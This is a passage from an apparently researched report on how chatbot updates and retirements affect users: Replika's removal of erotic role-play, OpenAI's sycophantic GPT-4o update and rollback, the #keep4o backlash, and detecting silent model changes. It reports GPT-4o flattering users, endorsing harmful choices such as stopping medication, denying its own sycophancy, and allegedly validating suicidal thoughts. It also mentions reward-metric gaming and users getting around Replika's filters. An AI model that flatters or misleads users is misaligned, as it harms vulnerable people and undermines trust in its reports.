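| Companion stays the same | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| Companion becomes cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |

The option to return reduced mourning for a companion that had turned cold (d = 0.44), but mourning remained well above the level for an unchanged companion. When nothing had changed, the same option increased mourning (d = 0.40). De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the option may have made people suspect a hidden difference.

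Participants also answered questions about identity discontinuity, the sense that the companion was no longer the same, and about how much the update had devalued the product for them. The researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect runs through an intermediate factor. They attributed 31.3 points of mourning (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 39.4) and 36.9 points of devaluation (29.7 to 43.7) to perceived discontinuity. Coldness raised mourning by about 32 points, averaged over both columns of the table, so nearly all of the increase was associated with perceived discontinuity.

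The experiment shows that describing a companion as cold makes people expect to mourn it, but it doesn't prove that they mourn because they believe the original companion has gone. People answered all the questions on one page, about an update they had only imagined, and feeling a loss may have led them to agree that the companion had gone. The researchers also departed from the analysis they had registered in advance. They had expected that the option to return would soften mourning after people perceived a discontinuity, but it appeared instead to make people less likely to perceive one.

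A further experiment with 302 users tested reactions to improvements. One group imagined a companion that understood language and emotional context better. Another imagined one that could talk to more than 8,000 other users at once and be deeply in love with over 600 of them. Both groups agreed that the new version was technically more capable. Yet mourning averaged 21.4 in the first group (d = 0.36) and 40.0 in the second (d = 1.01), compared with 13.9 among people whose companion stayed the same. Perceived discontinuity averaged 45.7 and 57.2 in the two groups, compared with 18.4 among people whose companion stayed the same. A provider that tested only the new version's capabilities would not detect these reactions.

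The results apply most directly to changes in how a companion treats its user. Luka removed a particular feature, and the imagined companion became cold. Neither case is like a general loss of quality, such as a chatbot making more factual mistakes but remaining as affectionate as before. In a supplementary experiment, participants thought that removing erotic role-play or making the companion cold disrupted its identity more than removing its facial expressions. Most of the evidence about real events also comes from one app, although some users of GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, later grieved its retirement too.

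### How users explained the change

Rocha (2025), in *We Share an Unbreakable Bond*, studied how people on a Replika forum with 79,000 members made sense of their chatbots. She read posts and screenshots that users shared but did not interview them. She describes their reasoning in detail but cannot say how many people held each view.

A Replika's replies came partly from a language model, which picked up the user's way of typing, and partly from ready-made scripts. Users thought slang, typing errors and jokes came from their own Replika, and formal or standardised sentences came from the company, Luka. One user posted a conversation in which user and chatbot affectionately shared their sadness. When the user wrote of hating the chatbot's creators, the reply read as if the company had written it, and the user titled the post "Propaganda from Luka".

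After Replika introduced the filters, users called the evasive replies "nanny messages" and described their chatbots as "lobotomized". Some assured their Replika that the messages were not its fault, and one urged others not to berate their chatbots for replies that came from a filter. Users also taught one another which words triggered the scripted replies and how to get around them.

These users thought the companion was still there and that the company was overriding what it said. Others believed it was gone, and one man told Tong, "The person I knew is gone." Another customer, Travis Butterworth, sometimes caught glimpses of his old companion before it turned cold again, and he suspected further updates. People who believed the companion survived behind a filter could keep trusting it while they lost trust in Luka. Their belief fit Luka's own description of the change, but they couldn't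 check it. Vice reported unconfirmed rumours of a larger language model at the time, and nobody outside the company could tell whether an odd reply came from a filter, a script or a new model.

### Which harms came from the decision, and which from how Luka carried it out?

Luka's reasons are disputed. Kuyda told Tong that neither the Italian ban nor investor pressure played a part. She said she wanted to set safety and ethical standards for the industry and to draw the line at "PG-13 romance". If the filters began in January, as giovanh wrote, that would support her account. But De Freitas and colleagues describe the removal as a response to the ban. In a letter to the authority on 31 March 2023, Luka listed its restriction of sexual chats to users active on 1 February among its measures relating to the ban. The letter is weak evidence of the original motive, because Luka was asking the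 authority to lift the ban and had reason to mention anything that might help.

Adults who valued erotic role-play would have lost it even with a year's notice, because Luka had decided to remove it. There were reasons to act, since the app did not keep children out and some adults had received unwanted advances. But Luka could have protected children without removing the feature for every adult. The Italian authority's conditions of June 2023 covered age checks, privacy and the reporting of inappropriate content, and did not require Luka to end sexual conversations between adults and their chatbots. Luka itself offered to keep the Italian version romantic but not sexual.

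Much of the other harm came from how Luka made the change. It gave no notice, so people found out when a chatbot they regarded as a partner rejected them. The forum's moderators posted links to suicide-prevention services while the company left users to guess what was happening. *Replika reveals a fundamental chatbot dilemma by censoring erotic chats*, published by The Decoder, describes reports that the filters also reacted to non-erotic conversations about relationships. Some users told Vice that their Replika no longer seemed to remember them. People who had bought a year's subscription for the romantic features had to ask for refunds, which some received. Luka could have kept its decision and still spared people much of this by announcing the date in advance, filtering more precisely and refunding subscribers automatically.

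Nobody has measured how much of the harm came from the way the change was made and how much from the loss itself. De Freitas and colleagues did not test whether advance notice reduces mourning. Their experiment with the option to return suggests that a better procedure helps but leaves much of the loss, since mourning fell only from 50.6 to 39.0. They conclude that companies should above all avoid changes that break a companion's perceived identity, but a company can't follow that advice when the behaviour people are attached to is dangerous.

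In Italy, Luka blocked the whole app, not just its romantic features. The block was sudden for users there because the Italian data protection authority made its order effective immediately, citing the risk to children. A regulator may have to accept such disruption in an emergency, but the order made no provision for adults who relied on the app.

Luka was able to restore the earlier version in March, so it must still have had it. It could therefore have offered existing customers a choice of versions from the start and closed the romantic features only to new users, who had not yet formed an attachment to them. That would have spared existing users the loss, but a sign-up date doesn't establish a user's age, so a child who had joined in January could also have qualified for the old version unless Luka's other safeguards had blocked them.

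## How did an update make GPT-4o sycophantic, and what did the rollback show?

In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, sycophantic. A sycophantic model praises its users or agrees with them too readily, even when they are wrong or plan something harmful. Unlike Luka, which changed Replika on purpose, OpenAI made this change to its far more widely used chatbot by mistake, and withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that the updated model had also fuelled people's anger and urged them to act on impulse.

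### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. In its *Model Release Notes* for 25 April, OpenAI listed better problem-solving in science and mathematics, a change in when the model saved memories, and "subtle changes to the way it responds". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced improvements in intelligence and personality but conceded that the model still flattered people too much.

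Over the weekend, users posted examples. VentureBeat (2025) describes one who proposed selling excrement on a stick as a gag gift, which the model called genius, suggesting an investment of $30,000. Another user pretended to have paranoid delusions, and the model praised their clarity. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) mentions a Reddit user who said ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine. Some of these users were testing the model, and the posts don't show how often it gave such answers or how many people acted on them.

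By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) confirms that all users had the older version by late Tuesday. OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on Tuesday and a fuller one on 2 May.

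The new system prompt was only a stopgap. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) later explained that system prompts are easy to change but affect a model's answers less than post-training does. The sycophancy was in the weights, so OpenAI had to replace them.

This was a borderline case of a silent update. OpenAI gave a date for it but kept the name "GPT-4o" and didn't warn users in the release note that the model would agree with them more. OpenAI later admitted that it hadn't actively announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle.

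### How training came to reward flattery

By May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o that focused on personality and helpfulness. To make such an update, the company tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them in one model. In post-training, the model first learns to imitate good answers written by people or other models. Then, in reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, OpenAI scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

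The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* summarises a Stanford study in *Science*, which found that 11 models sided with people about personal dilemmas 49% more often than humans did. The study's 2,400 participants preferred the flattering answers and became more convinced that they were right.

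OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It published no weights, but invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal favours a candid answer and the new signal favours a flattering one:

| | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| New signal | 0.40 | 0.90 |
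| Total if the new signal counts for 20% | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Total if the new signal counts for 40% | 0.64 | 0.66 |

The candid answer still scores higher when 20% of the weight is on pleasing the user, but at 40% the flattering answer is slightly ahead. Because training keeps favouring the higher score, even a small lead can change the model's habits. Two adjustments that each moved 20% of the weight towards pleasing the user would therefore pass separate tests but make the model more flattering when combined. OpenAI reported a similar problem with its update, which also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial individually.

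ChatGPT's memory feature lets the model use what a person told it in earlier conversations. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

This explanation is OpenAI's own, and the company called it an early assessment. OpenAI had first given a simpler explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In that first account, it also described thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a normal part of training, but in the second it called them an additional signal, so it isn't clear how much of their use was new. Outsiders can't settle this without access to the reward signals.

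### Why the checks missed it

None of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release specifically tracked sycophancy. Its offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions before release, covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly dealt with malicious users seeking direct harm, though OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy internally for a while, and its Model Spec discourages such behaviour, but it had not yet made research on related problems, such as emotional reliance, part of the release process.

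OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new model to a small number of users and compared the results with those of the existing version. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the model. These users seemed to like the new model. VentureBeat reports that Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, said in a Reddit Q&A after the rollback that some users had liked the outgoing personality, particularly for brainstorming.

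The A/B test could hardly have caught this fault, because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that the update had trained the model to win. A thumbs-up from someone pleased to be told to stop taking their medicine counts as much as one for a correct answer, and users give these ratings before any harm occurs.

Some experienced staff who talked with the model before release thought it "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody in this testing explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against favourable test results and launched the model, which it later called the wrong decision. Willison (2025), a programmer commenting on OpenAI's account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thinks the company's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over its testers.

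The testers' unease was a reason to delay the launch and design a test for what bothered them, because they were the only check that didn't depend on prepared questions or user approval. OpenAI had some reason to overrule them, since a vague impression is weak evidence and testers will dislike some updates that turn out well.

### What the episode means for people who rely on a model

The update made the model less candid, though its scores on other tests looked good. An insurer that checked only whether its model sorted claims correctly might have found nothing wrong, even if the model had become more willing to endorse a claims handler's bad idea. In ChatGPT, the model kept the name GPT-4o, so users had to infer the change from its answers.

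Asking the model didn't help either. In BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-4o just got an upgrade that everyone immediately hated* (2025), a journalist asked GPT-4o about the complaints. It first denied being sycophantic and acknowledged the problem only after he told it to search the web. A model's answers are not reliable evidence of how an update changed its weights.

The public noticed quickly because the flattery was crude. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, argued that people were talking about GPT-4o because it was "really, really bad at being a sycophant". A model that flattered more skilfully might have kept its users' approval for months. Public complaints are therefore a poor safeguard against small changes in a model's candour, especially when a product has few users who could compare their experiences.

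Because OpenAI controlled the model, it could release the faulty update in roughly a day and withdraw it in another. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If people had downloaded the model themselves, cautious users could have waited before installing the update, but OpenAI could not have removed it from the computers of anyone who had already installed it. Developers who had pinned a dated snapshot through the API kept their old version. According to The Decoder, the alias "chatgpt-4o-latest" followed ChatGPT's newest model.

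A fast rollback also requires the provider to admit the fault and to have a good earlier version ready. Luka took about seven weeks to restore the old Replika, and then only for existing customers. OpenAI acted within days, but the version it restored may still have been somewhat sycophantic, since Altman had blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" and not just the latest.

### What OpenAI promised and what it has done since

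In its two accounts, OpenAI promised to:

- treat hallucination (stating false things as fact), deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good
- test for sycophancy before release and improve its other tests
- give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model first in an "alpha" phase
- announce even subtle changes to ChatGPT's models, and explain the known limitations of incremental updates
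- let users choose among several default personalities.

The promise to test for sycophancy is the best documented. In August 2025, OpenAI published results from a fixed set of messages likely to provoke sycophantic answers. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests on real conversations, GPT-5's main model was sycophantic 69% less often with free users and 75% less often with paying users than GPT-4o was. However, OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the model might partly have learned to score well.

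Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that researchers from City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce potentially delusional beliefs.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, published in October 2025, later introduced tests for two related problems: unhealthy emotional reliance and poor responses to people who show signs of delusion or mania. OpenAI ran the tests retrospectively on the version of 15 August, which gave acceptable answers in 50.7% of the emotional reliance cases and 27.3% of the delusion and mania cases. The version of 3 October reached 97.6% and 92.6%. OpenAI had chosen cases that its models handled badly, so the low scores don't describe ordinary conversations, but people had used the August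 version for seven weeks before OpenAI replaced it.

Sycophancy results have not become a standard part of OpenAI's system cards, the reports it publishes on its models' safety tests. The safety chapter of the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), which covers a later default model, has sections on disallowed content, images and mental health but no separate section on sycophancy.

OpenAI's announcements of updates have improved, though with gaps. In November 2024, it said only that GPT-4o mini had been updated and which users were affected. By January 2026, it was announcing even a system-prompt change that made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. For an incremental update in August 2026, it published a system card, *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), which distinguishes the July and August versions of models with the same name.

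But on 6 June 2025, five weeks after its promise, OpenAI reported that it was withdrawing a snapshot of another model, o4-mini, that it had deployed less than a week earlier. OpenAI had not mentioned the snapshot in its release notes until then. It had wanted to improve the length of the model's answers. This time the company's own automated monitoring found the problem, an increase in content that its filters flagged.

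On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasoned at two of its settings, and accidentally did the same at a third, "Extended", which people choose for difficult questions. It disclosed the reductions on 4 February, when it corrected the accidental one. For 25 days, people using Extended got less reasoning than before, with no entry about it in the release notes.

OpenAI has mostly not kept its promise to explain limitations in the release notes. Only two entries from May 2025 to August 2026 have a section on limitations. Both are from June 2025, and one covers a new model rather than an incremental update. The notes also mention no alpha phase, although OpenAI may have run one without listing it. OpenAI did introduce a choice of personalities, and by January 2026 users could adjust the model's warmth and use of emoji.

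Outsiders can't easily check the promise to block launches, because release notes and system cards mostly describe models that OpenAI did release. An update of 29 October 2026 at least shows that worse results on factual accuracy don't automatically stop a launch. OpenAI changed GPT-6 Luna, the model for ChatGPT's free users, to give shorter answers with less flattery. According to Infobae, the addendum to the model's system card reports more factual errors than in the version of 7 October on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than in the August model. Several health scores also fell:

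| Test (higher is better) | 7 October | 29 October |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |

OpenAI may have judged shorter and less flattering answers worth these losses, and publishing the figures improved on what it did in April 2025. But most users would see only the release note, which mentions the benefits but not the errors. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* reproduces the note. Mixed, an AI news site cited by Infobae, pointed out that the note also gave no comparative results for flattery, so users had no figures to judge whether the update had achieved its purpose.

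## Why did the retirement of GPT-4o cause such a backlash?

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice. It reversed the first removal, in August 2025, within days because users protested. The protest was larger when it retired the model on 13 February 2026, but OpenAI did not reverse that decision. By then GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for 641 days, 451 of them as the default. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, notes that no default model since the original ChatGPT had lasted as long. People therefore had an unusually long time to learn how it behaved and to build their work, or a relationship, around it.

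### The first removal

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and made it the default in ChatGPT. It removed GPT-4o for most users at the same time, so people who disliked the new model could not switch back. According to Wu, OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) recounts that thousands of users posted petitions, complaints and personal stories within hours. Some used the hashtag #keep4o, which gave the campaign its name. One student told Sam Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

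Within days Altman restored GPT-4o as an optional older model. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that only paying subscribers got it back, so free users lost access for good in August 2025. Altman then promised on X to give "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever retired the model, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026).

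OpenAI later explained that some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to other models, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. The reversal gave them that time and showed users that public protest could change OpenAI's decisions. It also gave users a promise they could hold the company to.

### Messages sent to another model

Choosing GPT-4o soon no longer guaranteed a reply from GPT-4o. On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced a router that could send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, "regardless of which model a person first selected". On 27 September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed on X that the system might switch to a reasoning model or GPT-5 partway through a conversation that involved "sensitive and emotional topics".

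The router is part of the serving layer, so OpenAI could send some messages meant for GPT-4o to a different model without changing GPT-4o's weights. People who talked to GPT-4o about their feelings were the most likely to trigger the switch. OpenAI had a good reason for it, because sycophancy is most dangerous with someone in distress. But some users trusted GPT-4o most in those conversations, and they could no longer assume that it was answering them.

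OpenAI had announced the router 25 days before Turley's post, but users couldn't tell from that general announcement which of their messages went to another model.

### The final retirement

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT 15 days later, on 13 February, along with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o4-mini and two versions of GPT-5. It argued that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now offered what users had asked for in August, including settings for tone and warmth. eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* interprets these settings as an attempt to let people adjust one model's manner instead of needing several models. A tone setting can make a new model friendlier, but it doesn't reproduce everything users had learned to expect from the old one.

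Fifteen days is hard to call "plenty of notice". Someone who used GPT-4o for a monthly newsletter could have tried a replacement on one issue at most. Developers, by contrast, had 91 days' notice before losing the API alias for the ChatGPT version of the model. In OpenAI's favour, subscribers had known since August that the company wanted to retire GPT-4o, and the reversal gave them six more months with it.

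Users kept their old conversations, which OpenAI moved to newer models. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* names GPT-5.3 Instant and versions of GPT-5.4 as the replacements. A user could reopen a months-long conversation and find all of it there, but a different model would write the next reply.

### Which GPT-4o ended when?

OpenAI offered GPT-4o in several forms and ended them on different dates:

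| Where people used GPT-4o | Notice given | End of access |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, ordinary conversations | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 |
| API alias "chatgpt-4o-latest" | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 |
| Custom GPTs in Business, Enterprise and Edu workspaces | Not dated | 3 April 2026 |
| API snapshot of May 2024 | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 |
| API snapshots of August and November 2024 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 |

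A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that a user has set up with instructions for a particular purpose. Organisations that had built custom GPTs on GPT-4o kept the model seven weeks longer than other users. OpenAI now plans to retire custom GPTs too. Its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* give 11 December 2026 as the standard retirement date for affected Enterprise workspaces and describe a way to convert the tools into plugins.

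The alias "chatgpt-4o-latest" mattered to people who hoped to keep the model by paying for API access. In March 2025 OpenAI wrote that the alias gave developers the version then used in ChatGPT, and that it planned to bring the same improvements to a dated snapshot. Wu found that OpenAI had not done so by August 2026, when the newest snapshot was still the one from November 2024. After 17 February 2026 people could still use a model called GPT-4o through the API, but only an earlier version than the one they had known in ChatGPT.

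OpenAI gave three months' notice for the last two snapshots, half the minimum it normally promises for generally available models. One complaint on OpenAI's developer forum was that the shutdown came "without required notice".

Press reports often mix up these dates. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* concerned only the alias, despite its headline. TechBriefly placed the first removal in August 2024, a year too early. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of how successive GPT models respond to vulnerable users, also gives February 2026 as the end of API access to GPT-4o. OpenAI also kept ChatGPT's voice and image features running, which adds to the confusion because they use models similar to GPT-4o.

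### Disrupted work and broken attachment

Lai collected 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o that 381 accounts published on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read all the posts and developed ten categories, which both then applied to every post. Their agreement was high, averaging 0.93 on Gwet's AC1, a measure that corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1.

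In about 13% of the posts, users described depending on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks. They had learned the model's quirks, refined their prompts and built routines around its answers. One called GPT-4o a partner in their creative business and said losing it without notice was a huge blow. Others found GPT-5 less creative, or unreliable for complex professional work. Like the insurer after an update, they no longer knew where the model would fail.

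About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model. People wrote about losing a friend, a source of comfort or a partner, and some had given the model a name. One user, whose companion was called Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." This user identified the companion with the model rather than with the name and history kept in the ChatGPT account. Replika users had described a similar loss when their companions' behaviour changed, but GPT-4o was a general assistant that many people also used for work.

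The two kinds of loss overlap. Lai found both in 93 posts, almost half of the 192 about practical dependence. A writer who works with the same model every day may value its suggestions and enjoy its company.

Wu, an independent researcher, studied a much larger collection of 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts, published between August 2025 and March 2026. GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, sorted the posts into categories that Wu had defined. It labelled 57,419 posts as having enough content to classify, and 22,879 of these gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o. A post could count towards two reasons.

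| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| Style and quality of its replies | 30.6% |
| Users' rights, such as choice and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
| Public interest or social ethics | 25.2% |
| Personal help with work, study or creative projects, and a shared history | 11.4% |

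Attachment is again the most common reason and again overlaps with practical use. Of the posts that mentioned personal help or a shared history, 63% also mentioned trust or a relationship.

Wu's percentages are provisional. The only reliability check so far covers the reasons, on a sample of 200 posts. One person's judgements agreed moderately to well with the majority of five models. Cohen's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance, was between 0.52 and 0.80 for the six reasons in the table. Nobody has yet tested the coding of the posts' topics and demands this way. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o mini on 14 January 2027, after which other researchers will not be able to repeat the coding with the same model through the API.

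Both studies cover only people who joined a campaign to save GPT-4o. Wu's collection averages almost ten posts per account, and people writing for a public audience may exaggerate their grief or anger. The studies show what kinds of loss people described, but not how common those losses were among the model's users.

Many of these users described the newer models as cold or robotic. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* measured whether later models had become less empathetic and found that they had not. The paper interprets #keep4o as grief over a broken attachment, "not a rational assessment of capability loss". That is too sweeping, because some of the users in Lai's study had compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o on their own work and found GPT-5 worse. They may have been right about those tasks even if GPT-5 was not worse in general.

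### Anger about having no choice

Many people objected to how OpenAI made the decision as well as to the loss itself. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote in August 2025. Lai used word lists to test whether posts that complained about lost choice also tended to demand users' rights. Rights-based language appeared in 27.7% of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice and in 14.9% of the others. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were not significantly more likely to express grief or attachment.

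Lai also found that rights-based language was most common in posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", appearing in 51.6% of them, but there were only 31 such posts. The comparison can't show that the lack of choice caused the protest. Complaining of being forced is close to claiming a right to choose, so the two kinds of language would tend to occur together whatever caused the protest.

Wu's results also suggest that many campaigners wanted more than the model's return. Of the 27,560 posts with an explicit demand, 46% called for OpenAI to disclose, explain or take responsibility for its decisions, slightly more than the 42% that asked for access to GPT-4o. Demands that OpenAI stop interfering with the model's behaviour, for instance through the router, appeared in 21% of these posts. Only 1% asked for compensation or another specific remedy.

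OpenAI could have met some of these demands without keeping GPT-4o. Giving users more notice and explaining the router more fully would have addressed complaints about haste and secrecy, but it would have done little for the person who had lost Rui.

### What does 0.1% of users mean?

OpenAI justified the retirement partly by low use, writing that "only 0.1% of users" still chose GPT-4o each day. It did not say whether this was a share of everyone who used ChatGPT that day or only of paying subscribers. People on the free plan could not choose GPT-4o. If OpenAI counted them and, for example, one user in twenty was a subscriber, then 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the option.

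Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's weekly users in spring 2025 would be about 500,000 people, though 0.1% of its daily users would be fewer. A daily count would also miss people who used GPT-4o only at weekends on most days of the week.

Use of GPT-4o was low partly because OpenAI had made GPT-5 the default and limited GPT-4o to subscribers, who had to select it themselves. But more subscribers would probably have switched back if they had found the newer models much worse, so the figure is still evidence that most users did not miss GPT-4o enough to seek it out.

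The campaign's reach is also a poor measure of support. The posts had 58 million views when Wu collected them, but one person can view many posts, and viewing a post doesn't mean agreeing with it. Petition totals are only the campaign's claims, and people can sign without ever having used the model.

### The case for retirement

Besides computing capacity, each old model requires support work and safety monitoring, as eWeek points out. When few people use the model, the cost per user is high. OpenAI wrote in January 2026 that retiring models let it focus on improving the ones most people used. It kept the GPT-4o snapshots in the API until 2027, so the retirement saved only the cost of the ChatGPT version.

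Some OpenAI staff also thought GPT-4o was unsafe. In November 2025, one who posts on X as "roon" called it "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would die soon. The post later disappeared from X. VentureBeat reports that an OpenAI employee argued the campaign to keep GPT-4o was evidence of the problem, because the model had become so good at pleasing people that it had led them to resist its retirement.

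The argument has some merit. People like flattery, so their loyalty to a model is weak evidence that it is good for them. But protest doesn't prove harm, since people also protest when they lose a useful tool. Treating every objection as a symptom of harm would rule out the possibility that a user has good reasons for wanting to keep a model.

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in a California court (*Raine v. OpenAI*). They allege that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. Seven more lawsuits followed in California in November. Four concerned people who had died by suicide, and three came from people who alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to delusions or other mental health crises. The plaintiffs blame the model's agreeable, validating style and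 accuse OpenAI of releasing it without adequate safety testing.

These are allegations. OpenAI denied responsibility for Adam Raine's death, and no court had decided whether GPT-4o contributed to any of the deaths or crises when the company retired the model in February 2026. Conversation records can show what the model wrote to someone, but establishing what that person would have done otherwise is much harder. OpenAI did not cite the lawsuits or safety as a reason in its retirement announcement.

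If the allegations are true, the warmth and acceptance that many campaigners valued also put other people in danger. Most users could have benefited from GPT-4o while a few came to serious harm. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5 was much less sycophantic, which is a good reason to move vulnerable users to a newer model. It is less clear that OpenAI needed to remove GPT-4o for every adult after 15 days' notice.

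### The retirements that followed

OpenAI has since retired models from ChatGPT much sooner after release. When GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-5.1 in December 2025, BGR's *OpenAI's 'Code Red' Week* (2025) reported that paying users would keep the older model for three months. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 on 11 March 2026, exactly three months later and about four months after its release. An insurer that used it in ChatGPT to sort 20 claims a day would have sorted only about 2,400 by then. Developers can use the model until 1 April 2027, more than a year longer.

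OpenAI removed GPT-4.5 from the API on 14 July 2025, three months after giving notice, but kept it in ChatGPT for longer. Its removal from ChatGPT caused a backlash similar to the one over GPT-4o, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date*. *Новую GPT-5.5 уже отправляют на пенсию. Модель исчезнет из ChatGPT 14 октября* (Jin, 2026) reported on 17 September that GPT-5.5 would leave ChatGPT on 14 October.

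OpenAI plans to retire GPT-5.6 Sol from ChatGPT on 23 December 2026 and replace it with GPT-6.2 Sol. The company said on X that it would "generally continue to retire models that are two generations back", which frees computing capacity for its more capable models. Users can now expect a model to go once two newer generations are out, but they still can't tell when that will be, because OpenAI has no fixed release schedule and hasn't said whether a step such as GPT-6 to GPT-6.2 counts as a generation.

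Infobae's *ChatGPT se renueva* (2026), published 27 days before the retirement date, describes hundreds of posts on X and Reddit asking OpenAI to keep GPT-5.6. Most of the objections it reports concern work. Some users complain that GPT-6 shortens texts too much and loses nuance, and others find GPT-5.6 more reliable for cybersecurity. TechRadar quoted one subscriber who planned to cancel over the decision. GPT-6.2 has advantages that these users may not notice, such as better protection for teenagers in conversations about emotional reliance and eating disorders.

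GPT-5.6 was less likely than GPT-4o to reinforce delusional beliefs, and it had been available for a much shorter time. The protest over GPT-5.6 is smaller, but it suggests that people can object to losing a model even if it hasn't flattered them or kept them company for years.

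## How can users detect a change that nobody announced?

Users often suspect that a provider has changed a hosted model, but one odd answer is weak evidence because a model's answers also vary by chance. To detect a change, users have to ask the same questions at different times, and repeat them enough times to tell a real difference from chance.

### The 2023 study of GPT-4

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the same questions on eight tasks. OpenAI offered the versions as separate snapshots, so the study compared named models and did not catch a silent update. But it showed what could happen to someone who used an alias while the model behind it changed. GPT-4's results included:

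| Task | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Programming answers that worked exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| The same answers after removing text that was not code | 52% | 70% |
| Telling prime from composite numbers | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| US medical licensing questions answered correctly | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Opinion-survey questions the model agreed to answer | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Multi-step questions answered through a search program | 1.2% | 37.8% |

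For the programming test, the researchers gave the model 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, and sent its unedited answers to the site's automatic judge. The share accepted fell from 52% for the March version to 10% for the June version. Although the prompt asked for code only, the June version had put quotation marks around its code that many applications use to display code neatly. The judge rejected those answers because the marks are not valid code. With the marks removed, the June version solved 35 problems and the March version 26. Some of that gain may be luck because there were so few problems, but the original fall was clearly not a loss of programming skill.

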